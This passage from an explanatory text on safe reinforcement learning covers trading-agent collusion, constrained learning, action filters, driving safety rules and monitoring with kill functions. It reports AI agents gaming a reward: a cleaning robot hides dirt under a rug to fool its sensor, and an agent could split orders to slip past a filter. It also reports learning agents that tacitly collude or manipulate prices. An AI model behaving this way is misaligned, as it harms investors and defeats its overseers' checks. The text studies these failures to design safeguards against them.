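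The learning agents usually settled on the same price, well above that level. Suppose both earn a margin of 10 cents a share and the tick, the smallest price step, is 1 cent. Sharing the client earns each agent 5 cents on average, while undercutting by one tick earns 9, a gain of 4. At a margin of 4 cents, sharing earns 2 and undercutting 3, a gain of only 1. Results still vary widely from sale to sale, because the client may not buy and the share may turn out to be worth more than the agent charged. As prices fall, the agents therefore find it harder to learn that undercutting is profitable. Meanwhile, they explore less, and they stop undercutting each other while it is still profitable.

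Colliard and colleagues say explicitly that this is not tacit collusion. Their agents have no memory of earlier prices and so could not punish anyone. Dou and colleagues call both of their mechanisms "collusion", but concede that Calvano and colleagues might not count the one based on bad luck. Clients pay too much either way, but a remedy that prevents punishment will not help them when the agents never punish.

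The agents also respond unevenly to changes in the market. After training, Colliard and colleagues made the share's value more volatile, which makes it costlier to trade with better-informed clients. The agents soon raised their prices. When the researchers made the value less volatile, the agents did not lower their prices, so clients did not benefit. Lower profits had reduced the agents' estimate of the profit from the current price until a higher price looked better. Higher profits raised the estimate for the current price, so the agents kept it.

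### Agents that push the price together

The agents described so far learn from past results how good an action is, without predicting how a series of trades will unfold. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) presents Dou's follow-up work with Goldstein and Ji, in which the learning algorithm also includes a planning component that predicts how current trades will affect later opportunities. The simulated market contains investors who buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling, as well as arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means.

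Suppose an asset's value rises from 100 to 102. The planning agents all buy heavily at once and drive the price to 105, which leads trend followers to buy too. The planning agents then sell to the trend followers, and the price falls back to 102. When there are enough trend followers, the planning agents learn to create and exploit such bubbles, both upward and downward, without communicating. Goldstein reports that agents without the planning component did not produce this pattern.

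Cooperation of this kind is harder to sustain than trading less. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each agent has a reason to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish an agent that stopped cooperating. The agents solved both problems with a more complex version of the price threshold.

Unlike spoofing by one agent, the scheme needs no false orders, so a check for orders that the agent means to cancel would not detect it. The destabilising result depends on how many trend followers the researchers put into the market, and real markets may have too few of them, or may have arbitrageurs with more capital.

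### How much of this applies to real markets

Goldstein told the ECB Forum that external validity, or whether results hold outside the laboratory, is of little concern with AI agents. People may behave differently in an experiment, but algorithms "do not know the difference". This answers one objection to laboratory studies, but the simulated market may still differ from a real one, and the simulated agents may differ from those that firms use. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. In their paper, he, Dou and Ji call their experiments a proof of concept and ask for future work with markets estimated from real data and agents that use deep learning.

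Each agent in the experiment uses a simple table of 46,500 entries, one for every combination of 31 price levels, ten values for each of two assets and 15 orders. Real trading models have far more inputs. This difference doesn't necessarily mean the results overstate the risk of collusion, since Dou and colleagues found that giving the agents a longer history strengthened punishment-based collusion. Collusion also persisted across a broad range of learning rates and speeds at which exploration faded. But the agents all had the same objective and the same perfect knowledge of the asset's value, which competing firms would not have.

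Training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second, with a trading day of six and a half hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion about 8,500 years. At one round per millisecond, the range is from less than a day to about eight and a half years. Few markets stay the same long enough for the longer of these training runs.

Dou and colleagues point out that firms avoid this delay by training in simulation. But then their agents don't learn together. Two firms that train separately may produce agents with different thresholds, so that one agent treats the other's normal trading as a breach and keeps punishing it. The experiments don't show whether this happens, because the agents in each market learned together from the start. Firms that bought the same agent from one supplier would have less trouble.

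The size of the measured profits should also be interpreted with caution. The 15 orders available to an agent ran from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one. An order of 146, which corresponds to the reported Δ of 0.75, is exactly in the middle of that range. By the profit formula above, even two agents that picked orders at random would achieve a Δ of about 0.68. At low noise, this hardly weakens the case for collusion, because the agents punished each other and their extra profit disappeared when they couldn't see the last price. At high noise, there is no punishment to observe, and it is harder to tell a bias against large orders from a failure to learn much.

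The effect of bad luck may still be the more likely of the two in practice. Two research teams found it in differently designed markets, and it does not require agents to have trained together or to share a threshold. The main argument against it is that nobody punishes a firm for changing its strategy. If a firm's engineers noticed that larger orders or lower prices were more profitable, the firm could switch and profit immediately, and its rivals would have to follow.

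Colliard and colleagues considered that possibility by letting the market makers choose how fast their agents learn and how long the agents explore. Neither market maker wanted its agent to explore for longer than in the original experiment. Exploration meant quoting many unprofitable prices, and an agent that learned to undercut gained only until its rival cut prices too. This shows that competition does not necessarily correct the problem, at least between two firms that can improve their agents only by trial and error in that market.

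Even if learning agents can collude, few firms may use them yet. The AFM's survey of Dutch high-frequency traders in 2022 found none using reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues say that large hedge funds and trading firms increasingly use AI, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved an order type on Nasdaq that relies on reinforcement learning. Neither development shows that competing speculators now learn from each other's trades. The simulations are good evidence that collusion can arise without anyone intending it, but a regulator cannot use them to determine how common it is or how much it costs investors.

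### What the law requires as proof

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain competition, including in financial markets. A firm that only observes its rivals' restraint and copies it has made no agreement, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Investigators therefore look for messages, meetings or other evidence of shared intent. Dou and colleagues trace this approach to historical cases and experiments that suggest people need to communicate to sustain collusion.

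Learning agents can collude without producing any such evidence. Goldstein concludes that the regulatory approach may have to change, but an alternative test is hard to design. Dou and colleagues could identify restraint because they knew what the agents knew and could calculate the competitive order. A regulator would see only that some firms place modest orders, which they might do because they are unsure of their information or are limiting their risk. A rule against holding back would also, in effect, require firms to trade more.

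A regulator could instead look for punishment by running several firms' agents in one simulator, forcing one to trade aggressively and watching how the others respond. Dou and colleagues used this test. It would require firms to hand over their agents, and it would miss restraint that comes from bad luck. Azzutti's proposed harm-based definition of manipulation would be easier to apply to planned bubbles than to collusion, because pushing a price past an asset's value leaves a trail of trades, while collusion consists mainly of trades that never happen.

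### Which remedies have evidence behind them

In slides for a workshop in spring 2025, Dou and colleagues list four ideas for future research: rethinking the law on market manipulation, limiting what agents can observe, having trading platforms run algorithms that counteract collusion, and preventing too many traders from relying on the same AI. They tested the second idea most directly, by hiding the last price. This ended collusion based on punishment, but a regulator could hardly stop a trading firm from using a public price. Dou and colleagues also warn that restricting an agent's memory or complexity can strengthen the bias against large orders.

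More exploration helps reduce that bias. In Colliard and colleagues' market, prices came closer to the competitive level when exploration faded more slowly. No market maker would choose to explore more on its own, so a regulator would have to require it of all of them, and the extra random orders would create new risks in a live market. Regulators could also change the tick, but Colliard and colleagues found that a smaller tick could leave clients paying more, because agents have more prices to try and so try each one less often.

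Adding competitors reduced collusion in both teams' simulations, but sometimes only slowly. In a 2024 draft of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, the agents' profit at low noise fell from 97% of the cartel level with two agents to 87% with six. By the formula used earlier, six competing agents would earn about 49% of the cartel level. Six agents that learned together would therefore earn over three-quarters more than six that competed, so a regulator can't assume that a market with half a dozen learning agents is competitive.

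## Constraints on what an agent may do

Carefully designed rewards and varied training make harmful behaviour less likely, but they don't rule it out. Designers can also restrict the agent directly. They can set a limit that its policy must meet by the end of training, or check each action after deployment and replace any that breaks a rule.

### Penalties and limits

As in the driving rewards described earlier, a penalty reduces the agent's reward, but the agent will still take the penalised action whenever it gains more than it loses. A limit rules out some policies entirely, and the agent maximises its reward among the rest, even if a forbidden policy would bring a higher reward.

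In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) compares training with and without a penalty in a small simulated world. A robot should carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that also counts a spot as clean if a rug covers the dirt. The first trained agent covered two pieces and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the agent covered dirt or ended an episode still holding some. The retrained agent covered nothing and delivered two pieces. The penalty probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because half of the new agent's training data came from demonstrations of cleaning without covering dirt. When an earlier version lost those demonstrations, its performance fell back towards that of the first agent.

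In this world, dirt that the sensor no longer sees is in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip. Therefore

pieces the sensor counts as gone = pieces delivered + pieces covered or still held

If the designer stops the episode before the agent can hide more than K pieces of dirt, deliveries cannot fall more than K below the sensor's count. This holds in every episode, whereas a penalty only makes hiding dirt less attractive. However, Osei trained an agent with the penalty but not with the cap. The guarantee also requires a complete list of ways to fool the sensor. There are two in a five-by-five grid, but nobody has such a list for a city or a stock exchange.

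### Constrained reinforcement learning

Researchers usually state the problem as

maximise J_reward(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

Here J_reward(π) is the average total reward of policy π, J_cost(π) is its average total cost, such as crashes per trip, and d is the highest average cost the designers will accept. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes the Lagrangian approach as the most common way to solve it. The agent trains to maximise

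J_reward(π) − λ [J_cost(π) − d]

while the algorithm keeps adjusting λ, the price of a violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + α [J_cost(π) − d])

Training raises the penalty for violations while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it once the agent is below the limit. Designers therefore choose how much violation to accept, and training finds the penalty that keeps the agent to that level.

In an exercise in Bista's textbook, an agent chooses between a bold policy, which earns 90 at a cost of 12, and a cautious one, which earns 70 at a cost of 5. The cost limit is 8. Each policy's score is its earnings minus a penalty for each unit of cost. When the penalty is zero, the agent picks the bold policy and exceeds the limit by 4. With α = 0.1, the penalty rises by 0.4 at each update and reaches 3.2 after eight updates. The cautious policy then scores 70 − 3.2 × 5 = 54, while the bold one scores 90 − 3.2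 × 12 = 51.6, so the agent switches to the cautious policy. If the penalty were instead fixed above 14, even the cautious policy would score below zero, and the agent would do better to stay parked.

### Limits that hold only on average

The price doesn't settle at 3.2. The cautious policy costs 3 less than the limit allows, so the price drops by 0.3 at each update until the bold policy looks better again. In every seven updates the agent uses the bold policy three times and the cautious one four times. Its average cost is then

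(3 × 12 + 4 × 5) / 7 = 8

which meets the limit exactly, although the agent exceeds it three times in seven. A neural network changes more gradually than this, but the constraint still applies only to the average.

A limit of 0.001 crashes per trip allows a policy to cause 1,000 crashes in a million trips, and those crashes can all happen in the same conditions. If 1% of trips take place in snow, a policy that never crashes on dry roads but crashes on one snowy trip in ten meets the limit. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a variant that gives each state its own penalty weight, λ(s), so that it can penalize violations more heavily in snow than on dry roads. Safe driving on dry roads then no longer offsets crashes in snow, but the limit in each state still applies to an average over what might happen next.

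The Lagrangian method also does not protect against violations while the penalty for exceeding the limit is still rising. In the exercise, the agent exceeds the limit for the first eight rounds of training. This is harmless in a simulator but would be harmful in a car learning on real roads.

### Limits on the worst cases

A trading firm can survive many small losses but not one very large one, so it may care more about its worst days than its average day. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. If a firm compares two policies over 100 equally likely days, each policy's CVaR at that level is its average loss on its five worst days.

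| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | Gains 2 on 95 days | Gains 3 on 99 days |
| Bad days | Loses 10 on 5 days | Loses 150 on 1 day |
| Average gain per day | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Average loss on the five worst days | 10 | 27.6 |

Policy B earns more on average, but if the firm requires a CVaR of at most 15, only policy A qualifies. Value at risk, an older measure, depends only on the result at the boundary of the worst 5%. On its fifth-worst day policy B gained 3 and policy A lost 10, so policy B would rank as safer by that measure despite its disastrous loss.

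To use CVaR in training, designers rewrite it as

CVaR = the smallest value, over all z, of z + (1/q) × average of max(L − z, 0)

where L is the loss and q is the share of cases that count as the worst. The number z acts as a threshold, and only losses above it add anything. For policy B the best threshold is −3, which gives −3 + 20 × 1.53 = 27.6, as in the table. Because the formula contains an ordinary average, it can replace J_cost in the Lagrangian method, with training adjusting z as well.

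CVaR is still an average, though over fewer cases, so it can hide a much larger loss. A policy that loses 87 on one day in 100 and gains 3 on all the others has a CVaR of exactly 15. CVaR is also harder to estimate reliably than an ordinary average, because the estimate depends on only a twentieth of the data. There is a 37% chance that a record of 100 days would not include policy B's disaster, and the firm would then calculate that even the policy's worst days bring a gain.

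CVaR also helps less with crashes than with trading losses if every crash counts the same. At 0.001 crashes per trip, the worst 5% of trips average 0.02 crashes, which is 20 times the average over all trips, so limiting one is the same as limiting the other. CVaR becomes useful for driving only when worse crashes count for more, for instance based on the speed of impact.

### Action filters

An action filter checks each action an agent is about to take in its current situation, regardless of how well the agent performs on average. Engineers also call it a shield, a term from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). The filter needs a rule, a model of what each action could lead to, a check that compares the two, and a substitute for any action that fails the check.

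The check has to look ahead, because by the time a car is about to hit something it may be too late to brake. Suppose a car moves along a row of squares towards a wall. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one square per step, and then it moves the number of squares given by its new speed. At speed 3, braking fully takes it 2 squares, then 1, then 0, so it needs 3 free squares to stop. If there are 6 and the agent proposes to stay at speed 3, the filter allows it, because the 3 squares it needs will remain. If there are only 5, the filter blocks the same proposal, although the collision is still two steps away. It substitutes speed 2, which leaves 3 free squares when the car needs only 1.

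When other road users can move too, the filter has to find actions that are safe whatever they do. Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game between the car and its surroundings, and work out in advance every state from which the car can always avoid losing. Their model of the surroundings can be much simpler than the real world, as long as it includes everything that could really happen. The filter then either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects its choice afterwards. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the agent is, because the filter doesn't need to examine the agent's neural network.

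With continuous controls such as steering and acceleration, the filter can pick the safe action closest to the one proposed. If the agent proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² and the highest safe value is −1 m/s², the car brakes at 1 m/s². Some designs learn the model from data. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a robotics paper, the filter searches for a nearby action that a learned network rates as safe, and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none. Learned models work where nobody can write the model by hand, but the safety guarantee then depends on the learned network's accuracy.

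### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The law expects drivers to take reasonable care, which is too vague for a filter to check. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose a numerical version called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wrote the paper at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The simplest RSS rule is not to hit anyone from behind.

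The car behind has to allow for the car in front braking suddenly. In the worst case, it accelerates throughout its own response time and only then begins to brake. The gap must therefore be at least

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car may accelerate during it, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. If the answer is negative, the minimum is zero. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers.

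Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m

or about two seconds of driving. When the gap falls below this distance, the car may do as it likes within the acceleration limit for half a second. After that it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse. With several cars nearby, the filter calculates the highest permitted acceleration for each and applies the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked the rules formally, including those for cars that meet head-on in the same lane.

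The rule's usefulness depends on the values used in the formula. If the front car might stop instantly, the safe gap grows to 65.4 metres, and a road full of cars keeping that gap would carry far less traffic. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 45.4 metres. A rear car that kept only 40.4 metres could then hit the front car at 6.3 m/s (about 23 km/h). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values. That seems right, since the choice trades the safety of people in both cars against everyone's travel time.

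RSS is meant to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a full motorway can't escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

### Rulebooks

Sometimes a car can't obey every rule. If a parked lorry blocks a lane with a solid line beside it, a filter that forbids crossing solid lines leaves the car stuck. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how their company, nuTonomy, handled such conflicts. A whole journey gets a score for how badly it violates each rule, such as the time spent above the speed limit, and a rulebook ranks the rules. If the ranking is complete, the better of two journeys is the one with the lower score on the highest rule where their scores differ, so a lower rule matters only when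 the journeys tie on every rule above it.

One of their examples has four possible paths at an obstacle:

| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the line? | Too close to the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Cross the line to pass | No | Yes | No |
| Cross the line and swing wider | No | Yes | No |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest, and the rule favouring short paths ranks lowest. If keeping a distance from the obstacle ranks above staying in the lane, the car crosses the line and takes the shorter of the two paths that do so. If staying in the lane ranks higher, the car stays in its lane and squeezes past the obstacle. The designers can also leave these two rules unranked, which makes either path acceptable. A rule against collisions belongs above all of these, so that the car waits when someone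 is coming the other way.

A strict ranking of rules can stop an agent from acting. If the top rule were to minimize the probability of a collision, a car that followed the ranking would never set off, because every trip carries some risk. The designers therefore have to decide what level of risk does not count as a violation.

The order of the rules can also have disturbing consequences. Censi and colleagues discuss a car that can't stop and must hit either an object in its lane or an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook gives avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by others, so the car hits the object. Applied strictly, the same ranking would make the car choose a fatal crash that was someone else's fault over a scrape that was its own fault.

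The ranking also limits what learning can change. Censi and colleagues suggest using local data to learn details such as the normal distance from obstacles, while engineers keep the safety rules fixed above them. They claim that the car can then adapt without ever compromising safety, even if someone tampers with the data. Tampering can't change the rank of the safety rules, but the car still has to predict correctly which paths lead to a collision.

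### How much constraints help in tests

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) compares several methods in the CARLA simulator. The table shows the percentage of drives without a collision. The action check tries the agent's actions from best to worst and takes the first that keeps a safe distance from the surrounding cars.

| Situation | No constraint | Lagrangian | Action check | Action check with revised rules |
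|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6 | 96.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Two lanes, cars cutting in | 5.0 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 87.5 |
| Merging | 97.3 | 57.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Exiting | 62.1 | 40.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

In ordinary two-lane traffic, both kinds of constraint prevented nearly all collisions. The Lagrangian agent did worse than the unconstrained one at merging and exiting, but the unconstrained agent's merging record is misleading because in at least 38% of drives it neither crashed nor completed the merge. The action check raised the share of completed merges from 59.3% to 87.0%, so it improved performance as well as safety. Exiting was harder, and even with the check the car took its exit in only 42.3% of drives, though the unconstrained agent never did.

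When other cars were made to cut in, only 38.0% of drives using the original check were collision-free. The revised rules, which among other changes treat a car near the line as if it were in both lanes, raised that share to 87.5%. The paper's own method, which adds separate networks to choose among the remaining actions when the check rules some out, reached 92.9%. On roads with more than two lanes, it still collided in 13.4% of drives with cut-ins.

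The scores of 100% come from little driving. Each drive lasted at most 40 seconds, at no more than 36 km/h, so 1,000 drives in the merging and exiting tests covered at most 400 km. A sober teenager drives about 75,000 km between crashes that the police record.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) shows a filter's drawback more clearly. It studies cars that join a platoon, a line of automated cars driving close together. The filter blocked a lane change if the joining car would hit one of its new neighbours within two seconds at current speeds. In the heaviest platoon traffic, collisions fell to between 0.0% and 0.1% of attempts, but the cars gave up on 2.8% to 8.3% of attempts, including a few that would have succeeded with little room to spare. The strongest learning algorithm, trained with a penalty for such close calls instead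 of a filter, joined successfully more than 97.5% of the time but crashed in up to 1% of attempts. With the filter in place of the penalty, it succeeded in 94.4% to 96.9%. The reduction in crashes justifies the lower success rate, because an abandoned attempt only leaves the car in its old lane.

Filters can also make collisions more frequent. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter in CARLA that braked hard whenever danger seemed imminent. Its collision rate was 0.408, against 0.262 with no constraint, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the sudden stops. The Lagrangian method reached 0.233. Their own version, which also tracks rules about the order of events, such as waiting at a red light until it turns green, reached 0.143. But they trained each method only three times, and the results varied so much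 between runs that the ranking is uncertain. Under every method, the agents completed less than a quarter of their route on average.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) presents a proof that an agent trained behind a safety filter can still reach the best performance possible under the safety constraint. Intuitively, a filter that blocks only dangerous actions removes nothing a safe agent would use. In practice, filters also have to block some harmless actions because their models are uncertain, and this causes most of the loss in performance.

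### Wrong rules and wrong models

The hard-braking filter applied its rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the effect of a sudden stop on the traffic behind. An agent trained with a filter in place also has an incentive to find gaps in the filter's rule. If a trading filter blocks any order for more than 1,000 shares, an agent that profits from selling 10,000 can place ten orders. Like a written reward, the rule can be satisfied without serving its purpose, so it needs a further limit on the total number of shares sold.

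In the cut-in tests, the rule about safe distances was reasonable, but the filter placed the other cars in the wrong lane. This kind of error is harder to notice because the filter appears to be working. A filter also depends on the car's sensors, and if they fail to detect a pedestrian, it will let the car drive straight at her.

Designers can allow for uncertainty by assuming the worst case, but this makes the constraints more restrictive. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a filter that receives late information about another car. As the delay grew, the filter intervened earlier and for longer, because it had to allow for the worst the other car could have done during the delay, whatever the car actually did. In the RSS example, raising the response time from half a second to one second increases the safe gap from 40.4 to 56.5 metres.

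### Agents that rely on the filter

An agent that trains with a safety filter never experiences the crashes the filter prevents. It may learn to drive at full speed towards a junction because the filter always brakes for it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that such an agent can become dependent on the filter and perform badly without it, but considers this harmless if the filter stays on in service.

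An agent driving a car on a public road should rarely make dangerous choices, even if a filter blocks most of them. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous choice at one junction in 10,000, and the filter misses one such choice in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous choice gets through at one junction in 10 million. If the agent learns to rely on the filter and makes a dangerous choice at one junction in ten, one gets through at one junction in 10,000, even though the filter works as well as before.

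An agent trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter blocks once it is added, which wastes time and can leave the agent stuck. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses the same filter in training and in service, so that the agent experiences the consequences of each override and learns to avoid needless ones. Designers can also subtract reward for every override. Either way, they should test the agent in a simulator with the filter switched off, because a low number of overrides may only mean that the filter misses the same dangers as the agent.

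### Rules about more than one action

A ban on market manipulation is hard to turn into a filter because a violation, such as spoofing, can consist of individually legal orders.

A filter can remember earlier actions, so it can easily enforce some rules about sequences. Alshiekh and colleagues mention a rule that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. An exchange or a firm could similarly require every order to stand for at least one second before its owner cancels it. In the earlier spoofing example, a false order for Apple shares lost money on average if it stood for a full second, so the rule would make that scheme unprofitable. Orders for Cisco shares filled much more slowly, so spoofing would still be profitable there. The rule would also make honest market makers lose money to faster traders while waiting to withdraw outdated prices.

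A stricter filter could score the agent's latest actions with Byrd's spoofing detector and block any order that looked suspicious. But whether a cancelled order is illegal depends on why the trader cancelled it. Two agents can place and cancel identical orders, one because bad news arrived and the other because it never meant to buy. A filter based only on the orders must treat them alike, so it will either block some honest trading or permit some manipulation. Tacit collusion is even harder to prevent this way, since a filter can only act on orders that the agents place.

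## Monitoring and stopping an agent in service

An action filter blocks only the dangers its designers foresaw. Other safeguards measure only an agent's effects, such as how many orders it has sent, how much money it has at risk or how close its car has come to another. They work the same way whether the agent misbehaves because of a badly written reward, a wrongly learned goal or an ordinary software bug. They seldom prevent the first bad action, but they can limit how many follow.

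### The path of an order

Trading firms have the most developed safeguards of this kind, because the law requires them. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the duties of firms that trade by algorithm. In the United States, the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), introduced Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including when their clients trade through them. Both remain in use. *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains how to apply the EU rules, and eCFR, an online edition of US federal regulations, still listed Rule 15c3-5 in July.

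Suppose an agent tries to buy a share that trades at 50.00. Before the order leaves the firm, a program compares it with preset limits. A price collar of 5% blocks any bid above 52.50. Article 15 of the EU regulation also requires limits on the value of an order, the number of shares in it and the number of messages the firm sends. Another check blocks orders that would take the firm past its overall risk limits. Orders count towards the limits as soon as the firm sends them, so an agent can't exceed the limits by sending a hundred orders before the first one trades.

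A collar around the latest price moves with that price, so an agent that buys 20 times, each time 1% above the last trade, pushes the price up by 22% without breaching a 5% collar. Article 15 therefore requires collars over a period of time as well as for each order. ESMA likewise says that when an algorithm splits a large order into small ones, the firm should check the running total of the small orders against the size of the original, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. The regulation also requires a throttle, which switches a trading system off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on.

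ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader can dismiss. The distinction mattered in an accident at Citigroup in London in May 2022. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator that later fined the firm, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order to sell $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up that listed 711 warnings but initially showed only the first 18 lines, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Prices fell sharply in the Nordic countries, and a review that followed led to ESMA's guidance.

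Firms choose the numbers for their own limits, so a careless firm can formally comply with limits too loose to be useful. ESMA expects firms to base these limits on data and to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on. It notes that some firms now generate trading signals with advanced AI, which can include reinforcement learning, and that these signals often lead to orders without human intervention. It doesn't say how many firms do this.

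Once orders are in the market, Article 16 requires the trader in charge of the algorithm to watch them in real time, along with a risk team that does not report to that trader. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. If the problem is serious, they can use the kill function, which Article 12 requires every firm to have. It immediately cancels any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm must also know which algorithm sent each order, so that it can stop one algorithm without stopping the others. A kill function cannot undo completed trades. The firm also has to shut the agent down, because an agent that is still running will send new orders.

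The exchange provides the last layer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member sends per second, and to be able to suspend a member, cancel its orders and manage extreme price swings. Exchanges usually manage these swings by pausing trading. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020.

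Limits and kill functions protect mainly against large, fast harm. An agent that spoofs with modest orders, or that has learned to compete less, can stay within all these limits. EU firms must also run software that looks for signs of manipulation, but it may raise its alerts as late as the next trading day.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of an error in installing software. The error involved no learning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

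Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for the router so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme that started that day. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and never retested Power Peg.

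In late July a technician copying the new code to the router's eight servers missed one. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached that server and started Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

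Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named Power Peg in an error message, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Once the losses began, engineers tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

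| Safeguard | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | None |
| Price collar | 9.5%, but it did not cover these 212 orders |
| Position limit | $2 million on the account that collected the unwanted shares, with no automatic block |
| Firm-wide capital limit | None that could block orders |
| Monitoring screen | No alerts, no display of the limits, and delays when trading was heavy |
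| Second person to check new code | Not required for the router |
| Instructions for an emergency | None on when to disconnect a faulty system |

An automatic block at the $2 million position limit might have kept Knight's loss to about $140,000, since the firm eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit within the first second. An alert within five seconds, as EU rules now require, would have arrived after about 7,400 trades, and someone would still have had to read it. At this speed a program has to stop the trading, and people can then decide whether to restart it.

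Before the accident, Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded they satisfied Rule 15c3-5. They had mostly checked that the existing controls worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule. A firm that installs a learning agent can make the same mistake if it tests each safeguard separately and never simulates an agent that sends orders without stopping.

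### Where a car should stop

A trading firm can cancel its orders instantly, but a moving car needs a place to stop. International rules for automated vehicles, including UN Regulation No. 185, call the resulting stopped state a mitigated risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN working papers on vehicle rules, a British paper from September 2026 lists reasons for such a stop, including a collision, a fault, a remote command, leaving the operational design domain, and a person in the car failing to take over when asked. A Canadian proposal gives three examples of where the car might stop: in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space.

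A driverless car's choice between stopping where it is and pulling over can put lives at risk. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h). Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and responded by trying to move out of the way of traffic.

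Perception was partly at fault, because the car had lost track of the woman. The fallback was also badly specified. Clearing the lane is a proxy for making the scene safer, and it works after most minor collisions, but Cruise's software let the car do this without first locating the person it had hit. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash.

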